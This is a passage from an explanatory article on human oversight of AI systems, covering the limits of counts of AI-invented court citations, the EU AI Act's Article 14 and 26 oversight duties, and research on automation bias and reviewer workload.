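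The count of court filings found to contain invented citations omits the citations that reviewers caught before filing and those that nobody noticed, so it does not show how well people review AI-written filings. If 500 filings with invented citations reached a court, reviewers would have caught half of the faulty drafts if AI systems had produced 1,000 of them, and 99.5% if they had produced 100,000. A rising count could also mean that more people use AI or that judges have started to look for its mistakes.

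### What European law will require of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit assessment. The main duties, in Articles 14 and 26, do not apply to these systems yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review explains that an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date from 2 August 2026.

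The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that providers, the companies that supply these systems, enable overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
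- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The demand for competence has the best support. Allegheny's call screeners could draw on their knowledge of the records, and very experienced readers in the clinical studies were often better at rejecting wrong suggestions. But competence depends on the subject, as the developers showed when they deferred to agents on unfamiliar libraries. A company that moves a recruiter from reviewing an AI's ratings of accountants to reviewing its ratings of nurses should therefore reassess her competence. Article 26 does not explain how to establish that a reviewer is competent.

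There is weaker evidence that awareness of automation bias helps reviewers. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed knew that agents make mistakes but still took shortcuts. In the training trials, people who had read a warning still followed many wrong suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, but the deployer decides how many outputs each person must review a day.

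Overseers who check one output at a time may also be unable to detect some malfunctions. Allegheny's workers compensated for many wrong scores, apparently without discovering the fault that caused them. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish reviewing single outputs from monitoring a system over many cases, which may be a different person's job. Article 26 supports such monitoring by requiring deployers to watch how the system operates and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

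The power to override an output is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to examine it. Neither article limits an overseer's workload, although the "necessary support" in Article 26 could include enough time. The company that He and colleagues studied had too few reviewers, so it left more of the review to software. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

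Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75%. If they overlook the same false matches, they still catch only half. The second check can also increase the number of correct matches rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of them, independently of the other, the pair rejects 19%. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

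Neither article explicitly requires deployers to measure how many errors their overseers miss, but Article 14 does require that people can oversee a system "effectively". To show that overseers do so, a deployer would need to test them on known errors or recheck a sample of the outputs they accepted.
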